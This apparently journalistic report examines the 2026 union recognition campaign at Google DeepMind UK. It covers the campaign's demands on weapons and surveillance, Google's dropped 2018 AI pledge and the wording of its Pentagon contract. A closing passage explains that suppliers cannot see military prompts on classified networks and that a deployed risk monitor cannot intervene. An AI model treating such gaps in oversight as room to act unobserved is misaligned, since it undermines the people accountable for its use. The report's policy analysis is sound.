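# What the Google DeepMind UK union campaign demands on weapons and surveillance

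## The letter of 5 May 2026 and the list of demands

On 5 May 2026 two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union, wrote to Google asking it to recognise them as representatives of Google DeepMind's UK staff. Supporters of the campaign behind the request object to what some of Google's customers do with its AI, and pay plays almost no part. They want Google to stop supplying AI to Israel and the US military, restore a promise not to do weapons or surveillance work, create an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse work on moral grounds. If the unions succeed, DeepMind will probably become the first frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) with a recognised union.

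### Google DeepMind and the two unions

Google DeepMind is the AI research laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. It builds Google's Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). It has its headquarters in London and about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, but the request covers only staff tied to the London office. Press reports in May put that group at about 1,000 people. By 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) gave the number as 1,200 in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

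*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts Google's British workforce at more than 7,000. These workers are therefore at most about a sixth of Google's UK staff, and a far smaller fraction of the company worldwide. Google itself holds the contracts they object to, with the Pentagon and the Israeli government, so an agreement covering one London office could change either contract only if it also bound the parent company.

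The CWU, best known as the union of British postal and telecoms workers, organises DeepMind staff through United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), its branch for technology workers. Unite is a general union with members in many industries.

Employees in Britain can join a union whether or not their employer approves. Recognition means that the employer also accepts the union as the body it bargains with on behalf of a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. Agreements reached through this collective bargaining normally apply to everyone in the unit, including people who never joined the union. An employer can grant recognition voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides applications for statutory recognition in Great Britain, and the CAC can require the employer to bargain.

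Alphabet's American staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, and Alphabet has never recognized it as a bargaining partner, though the union has occasionally won improvements for contractors and temporary workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026).

Google and the unions disagree about how much bargaining would cover. When Google turned the request down later in May, its spokesperson described it as a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Prospect, a rival union that signed a deal in November for access to Google's UK offices, expects recognition to cover somewhat more. Stan listed pay, flexible working and the way Google rolls out AI, but neither this list nor Google's includes military contracts.

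### What the letter contains

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, wrote the letter, although several newspapers called it the workers' or the employees' letter. He addressed it to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, according to Carroll's *Google AI workers demand union recognition over use of technology* (2026). The CWU shared it with the press the day it was sent, AFP reported in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (Alliance News, 2026).

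The central request is for joint recognition of the CWU and Unite. Chadfield gave management 10 working days to grant it voluntarily or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated negotiations. Otherwise, the unions would begin the formal legal process. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* reported that they named the CAC as the body they would turn to. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, Chadfield wrote, "I hope that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary," and looked forward to "a spirit of co-operation".

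The 10 working days ended on 19 May, counting from the day after the letter. DeepMind's leadership replied that day, refusing voluntary recognition but offering talks through the public conciliation service Acas, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

The demands about weapons and surveillance seem to be absent from the letter. Computer Weekly cited the letter only for the request, the deadline and Chadfield's hope of avoiding the statutory route, and separately reported the demands as what the workers were seeking. Morning Star's *Google DeepMind workers launch union recognition bid* quoted the demands and attributed them to the CWU. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, likewise quoted at least the demand about the US and Israeli militaries and attributed it to a CWU statement.

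Only the website AI Directory, in a summary of a report in The Verge, placed commitments on weapons, surveillance and moral refusal in the letter itself. Its wording is close to Gizmodo's description of a list that UTAW posted online, so the summary most likely combined the two documents. Chadfield may have mentioned the demands somewhere in the letter, but the reporters who quoted it directly give no indication of this.

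Google could have granted everything in the letter without conceding anything about weapons, because union recognition only determines who negotiates. It could also refuse the letter, or answer it politely, without taking a position on the military work.

### The demands, document by document

Three documents from early May contain the demands: the CWU's press statement of 5 May; the UTAW list, which Gizmodo described as a list of demands from DeepMind staff; and an opinion article that a DeepMind employee wrote for the day of the letter, published by ZNetwork. The article has less authority than the union documents because an individual wrote it, but it covers points they omit.

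| Demand | CWU statement | UTAW list, in Gizmodo's summary | Employee's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google restores its 2018 pledge against AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance, which it removed in February 2025. | Yes | Yes, as a call for stronger AI principles | In a narrower form |
| Google ends the use of its AI by Israel and by the US military. | Yes | Not mentioned | Military contracts as a subject for negotiation |
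| Google creates an independent body to oversee the ethics of its work. | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Each employee gains the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google gives whistleblowers stronger protection. | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Google gives assurances about redundancies caused by automation. | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

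Only the right to refuse appears in all three in much the same form. The demand about redundancies is the most typical of a union and the least documented. It appears in the employee's article and in Tech Newsday, which reported that workers may seek safeguards against layoffs driven by automation and more transparency about where Google deploys its AI. AI Directory mentioned a related wish for a say over AI that affects employees' jobs.

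The wording of the ban on weapons and surveillance varies in ways that would matter in a negotiation. According to the CWU's statement, quoted by Alliance News, the workers want Google to restore a commitment "not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools", with no qualification. The pledge Google removed was narrower on surveillance. Nolan described it as covering surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, which left Google free to sell surveillance products that stayed within those norms. UTAW's version, in Gizmodo's summary, covers weapons, other AI systems meant to harm people, and surveillance technology that could violate human rights.

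The demand in the employee's article is weaker still. The employee pointed to the rival lab Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google, the employee wrote, had no reason to withhold "the same assurances". A company could give those assurances and still sell AI for human-operated weapons or for surveillance abroad. A request that Google "restore the pledge" could therefore refer to any of several commitments.

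The demand about the two militaries is also loosely worded. The CWU called for "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", which literally covers the whole Israeli state but only the armed forces of the United States. Most newspapers reported this as a demand about two militaries, which may well be what the CWU meant. The literal demand would cover more, because Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools, is with the Israeli government and not solely with its army.

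By 20 May the CWU had changed its emphasis. In its release on the coming talks with management, officials again raised the abandoned commitments on weapons and surveillance, the right of moral refusal and the ethics body, but did not mention Israel or the US military. The release was short and concerned procedure, so the omission is weak evidence of a retreat. However, the three demands they repeated are the ones Google could adopt as general policy without naming a customer.

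Supporters of the campaign also differ in what they hope a union would do. Some want particular uses of Google's AI to stop at once. One DeepMind employee, quoted in several newspapers, said the AI was already aiding what the employee called Israel's genocide of Palestinians. The employee said this "must end immediately" even if the military used the AI only for administration, as Google's leadership had told staff. Another worker, whom Gizmodo quoted, citing The Guardian, joined the union out of concern about authoritarian governments at home and abroad.

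Others want a say in decisions. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that unionisation could restore the leverage Google's employees had in 2018, when protests led the company to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone operations. The researcher imagined staff taking part in ethics reviews and deployment decisions, or even having a seat on Alphabet's board. Chadfield, in remarks to WIRED that Tech Newsday repeated, described the aim as "holding Google to its own ethical standards". Dave Ward, the CWU's general secretary, argued in Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* that AI developed without accountability harms society as a whole.

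An argument in the employee's article helps to explain why the list combines rules for the company with rights for individuals. The employee wrote that modern AI models generalise well beyond the setting in which engineers train them, so a company can use a model in war even if nobody who built it intended any military use. If that is right, engineers cannot avoid military work simply by declining military projects, because their ordinary work on improving Gemini may contribute to it. The right to refuse would protect people whose assignments are plainly military. For everyone else, Google's own commitments matter more, and the employee concluded that such protection "can only be reached through political means".

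### The 98% vote and the number of members

The CWU reported that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted in favour, though several headlines in May said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. In a later CWU release, union officials specified that the voters belonged to the UTAW branch and that the question was whether to seek voluntary recognition. Because the voters had already joined the union, a lopsided result was to be expected, and it is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. The CWU did not publish the number of ballots, so the 98% could represent 49 votes out of 50 or 294 out of 300. It also did not describe the vote as one on the demands, and it would be a stretch to conclude that 98% of even the members endorse each of them.

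Sources differ on the date of the vote. CWU officials placed it "earlier this month" in the release of 20 May. Gizmodo, relying on employees who had spoken to The Guardian, placed it in April, while Google was still preparing to sign its agreement with the Pentagon, and Stan also gave April. April is more plausible, because a May vote would have had to take place in the first few days of the month, over a long weekend, before the letter went out on the 5th. If so, the members voted before Google signed, and the signing cannot have prompted the vote, though reports of a coming deal may have influenced it.

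Google's first reply relied on the difference between union members and staff as a whole. "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionise," a spokesperson told Nolan, adding that the company had always valued constructive dialogue with its employees. The spokesperson called the request standard process, at a very early stage, and pointed out that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union. The reply did not mention weapons, Israel or the Pentagon. It is compatible with the CWU's figure. Nolan confirmed that nobody had held a vote among DeepMind's employees in general, the vote that would show whether the bargaining unit wants a union.

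In their public statements in May, the unions did not say how many of the 1,000 to 1,200 people in the unit belong to the CWU or Unite. The employee writing in ZNetwork referred to "a significant number", Carroll wrote of "scores" of workers demanding recognition, and CWU officials spoke of unprecedented numbers joining in the preceding months. The only concrete figure comes from press reports in April 2025, which said that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the CWU. That would be between a quarter and a third of the unit. Some of those people may never have joined, others may have left the company, and the campaign has presumably recruited more since the Pentagon agreement.

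Members are probably a minority of the unit on any of these numbers, so a ballot of the whole staff would depend on people who have not joined. The supporters Steinhorn interviewed hoped that more than half of the 1,200 would vote. If exactly half voted, a majority would be 301 votes.

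## Restoring the pledge against weapons and surveillance

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google deleted the list in February 2025, and the campaign wants it restored with different wording. DeepMind also has an older rule of its own, which is not among the demands reporters have described.

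### The sale of DeepMind and Project Maven

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year, Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, told Wired that the terms of the purchase prevented the use of DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Neither company has published those terms, so it is unclear how they defined the two purposes, how long they applied, or whether anyone outside Google could enforce them. As Hassabis described them, they made no exception for defensive or administrative work. But they covered only DeepMind's technology, which has been hard to identify since April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form the lab that developed Gemini.

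Google itself had no comparable rule when it began work on Project Maven, in which its software analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In the spring of 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to drop the contract, and dozens resigned, according to Fortune (2018).

Google said the technology was only for "non-offensive" uses. Other workers in the industry disputed that label in a petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, arguing that even technology with harmless aims often has consequences its designers did not intend. Maven's later history partly supports their argument. Computer Weekly reports that the US has used it for targeting in the Iran war. Other contractors had been developing the system for years by then, so this is not evidence of what Google's own software did, but it does show that a programme for analysing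 footage can become one for selecting targets.

On 1 June 2018 a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven, according to the Arms Control Association. Google let the contract run out instead of breaking it, and left the programme in 2019. If it restored the pledge in the same way today, it could keep its existing contracts until they expired.

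### The 2018 wording

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Seven of them were aims, such as safety, accountability and privacy. After these came a list of applications that Google would not pursue. In Google's *AI Principles*, the company undertook not to "design or deploy" AI for:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
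- weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The words "principal" and "directly" narrow the entry on weapons considerably. A product with many uses can fall outside the ban because of "principal", even if some customers use it to hurt people. A product that helps an army without taking part in an attack can fall outside it because of "directly". The word "implementation" broadens the entry, since it lets critics judge a technology by how people use it, regardless of what its designers intended.

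It is also unclear whether the test of principal purpose applies to weapons themselves. Fortune assumed that it did, and complained that readers could not tell which weapons Google meant. On a broader reading, Google ruled out all weapons and applied the test only to other technologies. The company's cloud division seems to have taken the broader reading. In a post on the same day, Google announced without qualification that it would not support the use of AI for "weaponized systems".

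The list suits a product with a single job better than a general model like Gemini, which can both translate letters and describe aerial photographs. Causing injury is not the principal purpose of Gemini as a whole, but an army could use it to build a system whose main function was to select targets. Whether the list ruled this out would depend on whether Google assessed the model or the army's system. The principles gave Google some room to be lenient, because they said that in assessing potentially harmful uses it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers or developing custom solutions. This was a minor point in 2018, but it matters much more now that governments license general models, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 agreement with Google.

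Google never promised to avoid all military work. Pichai named cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare as areas where it might work with the military, and the cloud division assured customers that it was still doing everything it could within the guidelines to support them. *Google Revises AI Principles, Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications* later described the military work that the old rules permitted as non-lethal, such as communications, logistics and medicine.

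Google also did not promise that the list would be permanent. Pichai called the field "dynamic and evolving" and said that Google would adapt its approach as it learned. The company wrote the principles, interpreted them and could change them without anyone else's consent.

### The removal in February 2025

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that a copy in the Internet Archive showed the list still on the website the previous Thursday. A spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions.

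Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

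Hassabis gave more reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), published ten days later. He said there were now so many Chinese, Western and open-source models that much of the technology had become a commodity. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat, and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so. His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI.

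These reasons do not fit together very well. If models are a commodity, a refusal by Google would make little difference to what armies can do, but that would also weaken the claim that Google is uniquely suited to help. Hassabis's examples also do not explain why Google needed to drop the entries on weapons and surveillance, because the 2018 principles already allowed defensive work of this kind, and Pichai had specifically named cybersecurity.

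A better case for the change is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for their use of force, so a company should hesitate before overruling a democracy on what its army may buy. A country whose best AI companies refuse such work may also fall behind rivals whose companies accept it. These are serious reasons to work with democratic armed forces, but they do not show that Google had to remove every fixed limit. A company could cooperate closely with the Pentagon and still refuse, for example, to build software that selects people to kill.

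The new principles contain no list of forbidden applications. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. When the user is an army, those goals may include attacking people. Hassabis and Manyika also promised to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. In 2018 Google applied that test only to technologies likely to cause overall harm, and ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance however large the benefits.

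Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google now promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how, and argued that AI is sometimes too risky to use. Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* compares the old and new passages on human rights and similarly criticizes the softer language. The criticism seems right. Employees could argue that a proposed contract violated the old list. Under the new principles, they would have to show that Google's oversight was inappropriate or its assessment of the risks mistaken, and they would usually lack the information to do either.

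*AI workers against the war machine*, a ZNetwork article by a DeepMind employee, says that several hundred employees signed a petition against the removal and that Google ignored it. It also says Google made the change without any input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team, whose job is to guide the ethical use of AI. Both claims rest on this one account. Hassabis signed the blog post, so DeepMind's leadership at least took part in the change.

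The employee traced much of the interest in a union to this episode. Staff had some reason to conclude that petitions no longer worked. In 2018 the Pentagon lost a contractor because of thousands of signatures and a wave of resignations, but a smaller petition seven years later achieved nothing. Google has shown no sign of reconsidering since. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) wrote that the updated principles continued to guide its work.

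### The wording the campaign wants

Reporters' summaries are the best available evidence for the list that UTAW posted online. Gizmodo reports that the list rules out weapons, AI systems "meant to harm people" and surveillance technology that "could violate human rights". Weatherbed (2026), in *Google DeepMind workers are unionizing over AI military contracts*, wrote more broadly that staff want Google to renounce "weapons, technologies, or contracts that harm or surveil people". The CWU's version, which AFP quoted in a report carried by Space War, is the shortest and has no qualifiers: "AI weapons or surveillance tools".

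All three versions depart from the 2018 text. They use the word "harm", which can include more than physical injury, such as wrongful detention or the loss of a home. They also omit the qualifiers "principal" and "directly", though "meant to" in Gizmodo's version partly replaces them by limiting the ban to systems with a harmful purpose.

The most important addition is probably the word "contracts", which appears only in Weatherbed's summary. The 2018 list concerned technologies, so Google could defend a sale by pointing to the product's innocent purpose. Under a ban on harmful contracts, Google would have to consider what a particular ministry or army was likely to do with Gemini. It could no longer justify the sale by saying that millions of other people use the model for homework and email.

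The table compares the texts by showing whether each would allow Google to supply AI for three military uses. The entries are interpretations, since neither Google nor the unions have published rulings on such cases.

| Use | 2018 pledge | 2025 principles | UTAW's list, as Gizmodo summarised it | CWU's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out targets in drone video | No, if the main function is to direct attacks | Yes, with human oversight and within international law | No | No |
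| Translating intercepted messages | Yes, unless the surveillance violates accepted norms or the system mainly serves to direct attacks | Yes, on the same conditions | Not if the surveillance could violate human rights | Probably not, if Google builds the tool for this purpose |
| Running military logistics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Picking out targets in drone video

Under the 2018 wording, Google could not have built a system that selects people or vehicles for attack, because such a system's main function is to directly facilitate injury. Software that labels everything in the footage is harder to classify. Google could have said the software's purpose was observation, and pointed out that an analyst and a commander are involved after the labelling and before any strike.

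In practice Google was stricter than that argument required. A company representative told a reporter in June 2018 that Google would not have joined Maven if the principles had already existed, even though Maven was officially non-offensive. The same wording could therefore have different effects depending on who at Google applied it, and the present leadership might be less cautious.

Under the 2025 principles, Google could supply both kinds of software. The principles require respect for international law, which allows attacks on enemy combatants and military equipment, so a targeting system that an army can use lawfully can meet that requirement. Google would also have to ensure appropriate human oversight, but it has not specified how much time or information a person must have before approving a target.

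The campaign's versions of the pledge would rule out target selection. The stricter ones would probably cover the labelling software too, because software that examines drone footage of people helps someone watch them, whether or not a strike follows. In negotiations, Google would presumably ask for an exception, since rescue services use similar software to find missing people.

#### Translating intercepted messages

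The 2018 entry on weapons does not normally cover translation, because injury is not the principal purpose of a translation system. An intelligence officer who reads a translated message may learn where to send a missile, but may equally learn that an attack is not coming. The entry would cover the system if an army connected it to a targeting process so that certain phrases generated names for a strike list, because its main implementation would then be to facilitate injury.

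The entry on surveillance is more relevant. It covers technologies that "use" information as well as those that gather it, so Google could not have avoided it by having someone else do the interception. But it applies only if the surveillance violates accepted norms. Translating an opposing army's radio traffic would hardly do so, though translating the private calls of an entire civilian population might.

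Under the 2025 principles, Google could agree to translate a population's calls or the army's radio traffic if it judged that the work respected human rights and that the benefits outweighed the risks. UTAW's version would forbid translating the calls but leave room for translating the radio traffic. The CWU's version doesn't make this distinction, but it would need to define a surveillance tool, because an ordinary translation model becomes one only when somebody feeds intercepted messages into it. A ban on making surveillance tools might stop Google from adapting a model for an intelligence agency but still allow it to sell the agency the standard version.

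#### Running military logistics

None of these texts clearly prevents Google from helping an army to schedule transport, maintain vehicles or order spare parts. Logistics can be essential to an attack, but software that plans deliveries of fuel and food facilitates injury only indirectly. A system devoted to supplying bombs to aircraft would be a harder case. The unions could argue that a ban on "contracts that harm" covers any substantial help to an army engaged in an unlawful war, even delivering food, because such help harms people. Google would resist that reading, and the 2018 text does not support it.

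Restoring the pledge would not go as far as some supporters want, because it would not cover logistics. The DeepMind employee who said that Google's AI was assisting genocide included purely administrative uses in that complaint. Only the separate demand to end military use would cover those.

Google defended its Pentagon work to Gizmodo by listing logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The 2018 pledge permits all of these. Diplomatic translation usually involves no interception, unlike the case of the intercepted messages. If Google's description of its military work is complete, it could restore the original pledge and give up little. A refusal would be easier to understand if the company wanted to keep the option of work closer to combat, or thought it could no longer police how customers use a general model.

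### The surveillance half of the pledge

The 2018 pledge was weaker on surveillance than on weapons. Google could apply the weapons entry by deciding what a technology mainly does, but the surveillance entry required it to identify norms that the world accepts. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York and an opponent of autonomous weapons, objected in 2018 that international norms on surveillance are contested. If governments disagree about what is acceptable, a company can pick the norm that suits its customer.

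States disagree about how far the right to privacy limits surveillance. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States, Britain and Israel have all ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The US government has long maintained that the treaty does not bind it outside its own territory, but many other states and UN bodies reject that view. Even courts that take privacy seriously have not banned mass interception outright. In *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception system had lacked adequate safeguards, but accepted that a state could run one with better safeguards.

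Google signed Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, in 2021, while the pledge was in force. Either the company thought the contract complied with the pledge or it did not apply the pledge strictly. Either way, putting the same wording back on the website would probably not end the contract.

Surveillance within the United States raises similar difficulties. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the Pentagon agreement, wrote that he had discovered Google had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for immigration enforcement, though he acknowledged that Microsoft and Amazon were more heavily involved. If such a contract helped officials track migrants, the phrase "internationally accepted norms" would not settle whether it violated human rights, as opponents would argue, or was ordinary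 law enforcement, as the government would argue.

Google's current position on surveillance is narrower than the 2018 entry, which made no distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance. The company told Gizmodo that it supports a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The difference should matter to staff in London because, if "domestic" refers to the country of the government doing the surveillance, an American agency could monitor people in Britain without violating the consensus.

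UTAW's wording deals with some of these weaknesses. Human rights are better defined than norms, because treaties list them and courts interpret them. The word "could" also means that the pledge applies before a violation happens. But almost any surveillance technology could violate human rights if misused, including a system that a court has authorised police to use against a kidnapper. Google would want to replace "could" with something like "is likely to", and the unions might have to accept that if they want a rule that allows any legitimate police work.

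The CWU's unqualified phrase would cause more problems. Read literally, a promise not to make surveillance tools would cover Google's own Nest home cameras, some of which use AI to recognise familiar faces. The union presumably means surveillance by governments. It may also be repeating a common simplification of the old pledge. Tiku and De Vynck's headline described the pledge as a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and Human Rights Watch wrote that it had excluded AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. Google's commitment was never that broad, so the unqualified version would be a new commitment.

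The demand was again loosely worded when Steinhorn reported on it in December. The organisers wanted to be able to refuse to work on technology that might enable governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or "conduct surveillance". As reported, this would protect staff who refuse the work but would not stop Google from giving it to someone else.

### Whether these are Google's own standards

John Chadfield, the CWU officer who wrote the recognition letter, described the campaign as "holding Google to its own ethical standards", in remarks that Tech Newsday repeated. The description is effective because it presents the unions as asking for consistency, so they don't have to argue about whether military work is wrong. It fits some of the demands more accurately than others.

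Google's current standards date from 2025 and allow a great deal of military work. Chadfield's description makes sense only if Google is still in some way bound by the deleted list. There is a fair argument that it is, since Google published the list to settle a dispute with its employees, and some people will have joined or stayed because of it. The employee who wrote in ZNetwork said that many at DeepMind joined because they believed in its mission of building AI responsibly. But Pichai said at the outset that Google's approach might change, and companies often revise their policies. The list gives the campaign a strong moral argument about broken expectations, but Google changed its standard publicly rather than secretly violating one it still professed.

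Measured against the 2018 list, Chadfield's description fits the demand on weapons well. UTAW's wording has the same aim, though it is stricter in places. The description fits the demand on surveillance less well, especially in the CWU's version, and does not fit a complete end to use by the US military at all, since Google promised in 2018 to keep working with armed forces. The 2014 terms would be a better precedent for that last demand because they apparently excluded every military application. But they were a condition of DeepMind's sale, and the unions would need to explain why they should now govern Google's contracts for products developed across the company.

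Hassabis has given a different answer, saying that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner considers this a denial of the obvious, because Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the end of the ban on weapons. Hassabis's claim is wrong about the published principles, since four prohibitions that were on the website in January 2025 were gone in February. He had also justified the change in Axios by saying that things were very different from eight to ten years earlier.

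More charitably, Hassabis may have meant the values behind the rules. Google still refers to international law and human rights, and Hassabis told Axios of continuing opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. But if Google's values are the same, it is harder to see why it should object to restoring the list. The company could argue that fixed rules are too crude for general-purpose models, but that would be an argument for changing the rules, and Hassabis would have to concede that Google had changed them.

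Turner's stronger point concerns a separate pledge from 2018, in which DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, then one of Google's most senior AI researchers, promised neither to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons nor to support anyone who did. Google's revision of its principles did not cancel that pledge. Turner argued in Transformer that people should keep a pledge even when doing so hurts them, and that Dean should therefore have threatened to leave over the Pentagon agreement. Turner wanted the signatories to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

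This promise is useful to the campaign because DeepMind made it in its own name and has not publicly withdrawn it. It is much narrower than Google's old list, since it does not cover surveillance or systems that propose targets for a human to approve. Whether selling a general model to an army counts as "support" is also disputable. Turner evidently thinks it can, at least when the seller cannot effectively prevent the model's use in autonomous weapons.

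Dean later left Google. In a note added in August 2026 to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the Pentagon agreement.

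## Ending use by the US military

The CWU wants the US military to stop using Google's AI altogether. Eight days before the union's letter, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Employees who opposed that agreement mostly asked for less than the CWU does. Anthropic, the one major lab that refused such terms, has been in court over the consequences since March.

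### The terms of the April agreement

The agreement amends one of the contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon signed with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025 (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The companies were to build prototypes of AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google's contract covered unclassified work, including the use of Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI (eWeek, 2026, *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*). The amendment extended the contract to classified networks. Google signed the amendment at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (2026, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*).

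The text of Google's agreement with the Pentagon is still secret. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. By September, the only documents the government had handed over about a classified deployment were OpenAI's. Most of what outsiders know about Google's terms comes from The Information, the technology news site that broke the story.

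The central term lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to 9to5Google's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, which cites The Information. Such a clause replaces the supplier's own rules with the law, which in practice means the law as government lawyers read it. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, warned colleagues in February about what that could include. He said the Pentagon had considered it lawful to kill more than 150 people in strikes off the coast of Venezuela. He argued that it could also lawfully use AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, because legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind.

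A second term covers the two uses that worry critics most: autonomous weapons, including target selection, and mass surveillance within the United States. In it, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is "not intended for" and "should not be used for" these purposes, but the sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control".

The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. This is one reason Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

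### "Should not" and "shall not"

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates an obligation, while "should not" normally expresses an expectation. If the Pentagon broke a "shall not" clause, Google could claim a breach and perhaps suspend the service or end the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, defines "shall" as an imperative and "should" as a course that officials follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. Those definitions apply to the regulation's own text and may not govern this agreement, but the people who negotiate Pentagon contracts know the difference. The words "not intended for" are weaker than either, since they only record what the two sides intended when they signed.

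The rest of the sentence gives the Pentagon more discretion. The reported wording does not define "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the military could satisfy Google's clause by following its own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Google. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervised it.

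Turner called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post that Axios quoted. That seems right, based on the reported text. The clause may still have some value, because a Pentagon lawyer could cite it in an internal argument and Google could cite it as a reason not to renew. But it could not stop a use the Pentagon had already decided on. Replacing "should" with "shall" would solve only part of the problem, because Google would still have to find out about a breach.

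### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A company that sells a model to ordinary businesses can log their requests and check them for misuse. Classified networks are separate from the public internet and from commercial data centres, and the government controls who may read their traffic.

Google told Bloomberg that it was providing API access, in which the customer's software sends requests to the model. The provider can normally inspect these requests. Turner guesses that in this case Google installs servers inside a secure government cluster that has no connection back to the company. Google described the access as "on Google infrastructure", which doesn't settle whether anyone at the company can read classified requests.

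Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon provides better evidence about how these deployments work. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to its model Claude, or access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The version for national security customers includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's rules on use are therefore contractual, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic had an interest in this account, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems, but the government offered no evidence to contradict the account. As an example of the result, Turner says that Anthropic's chief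 executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

A supplier in this position can keep a promise about what it sells, but it relies on the customer to report violations of any promise about how the product is used. Google's statement that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance is an opinion, and the company may have no way of knowing whether the Pentagon follows it when using Gemini.

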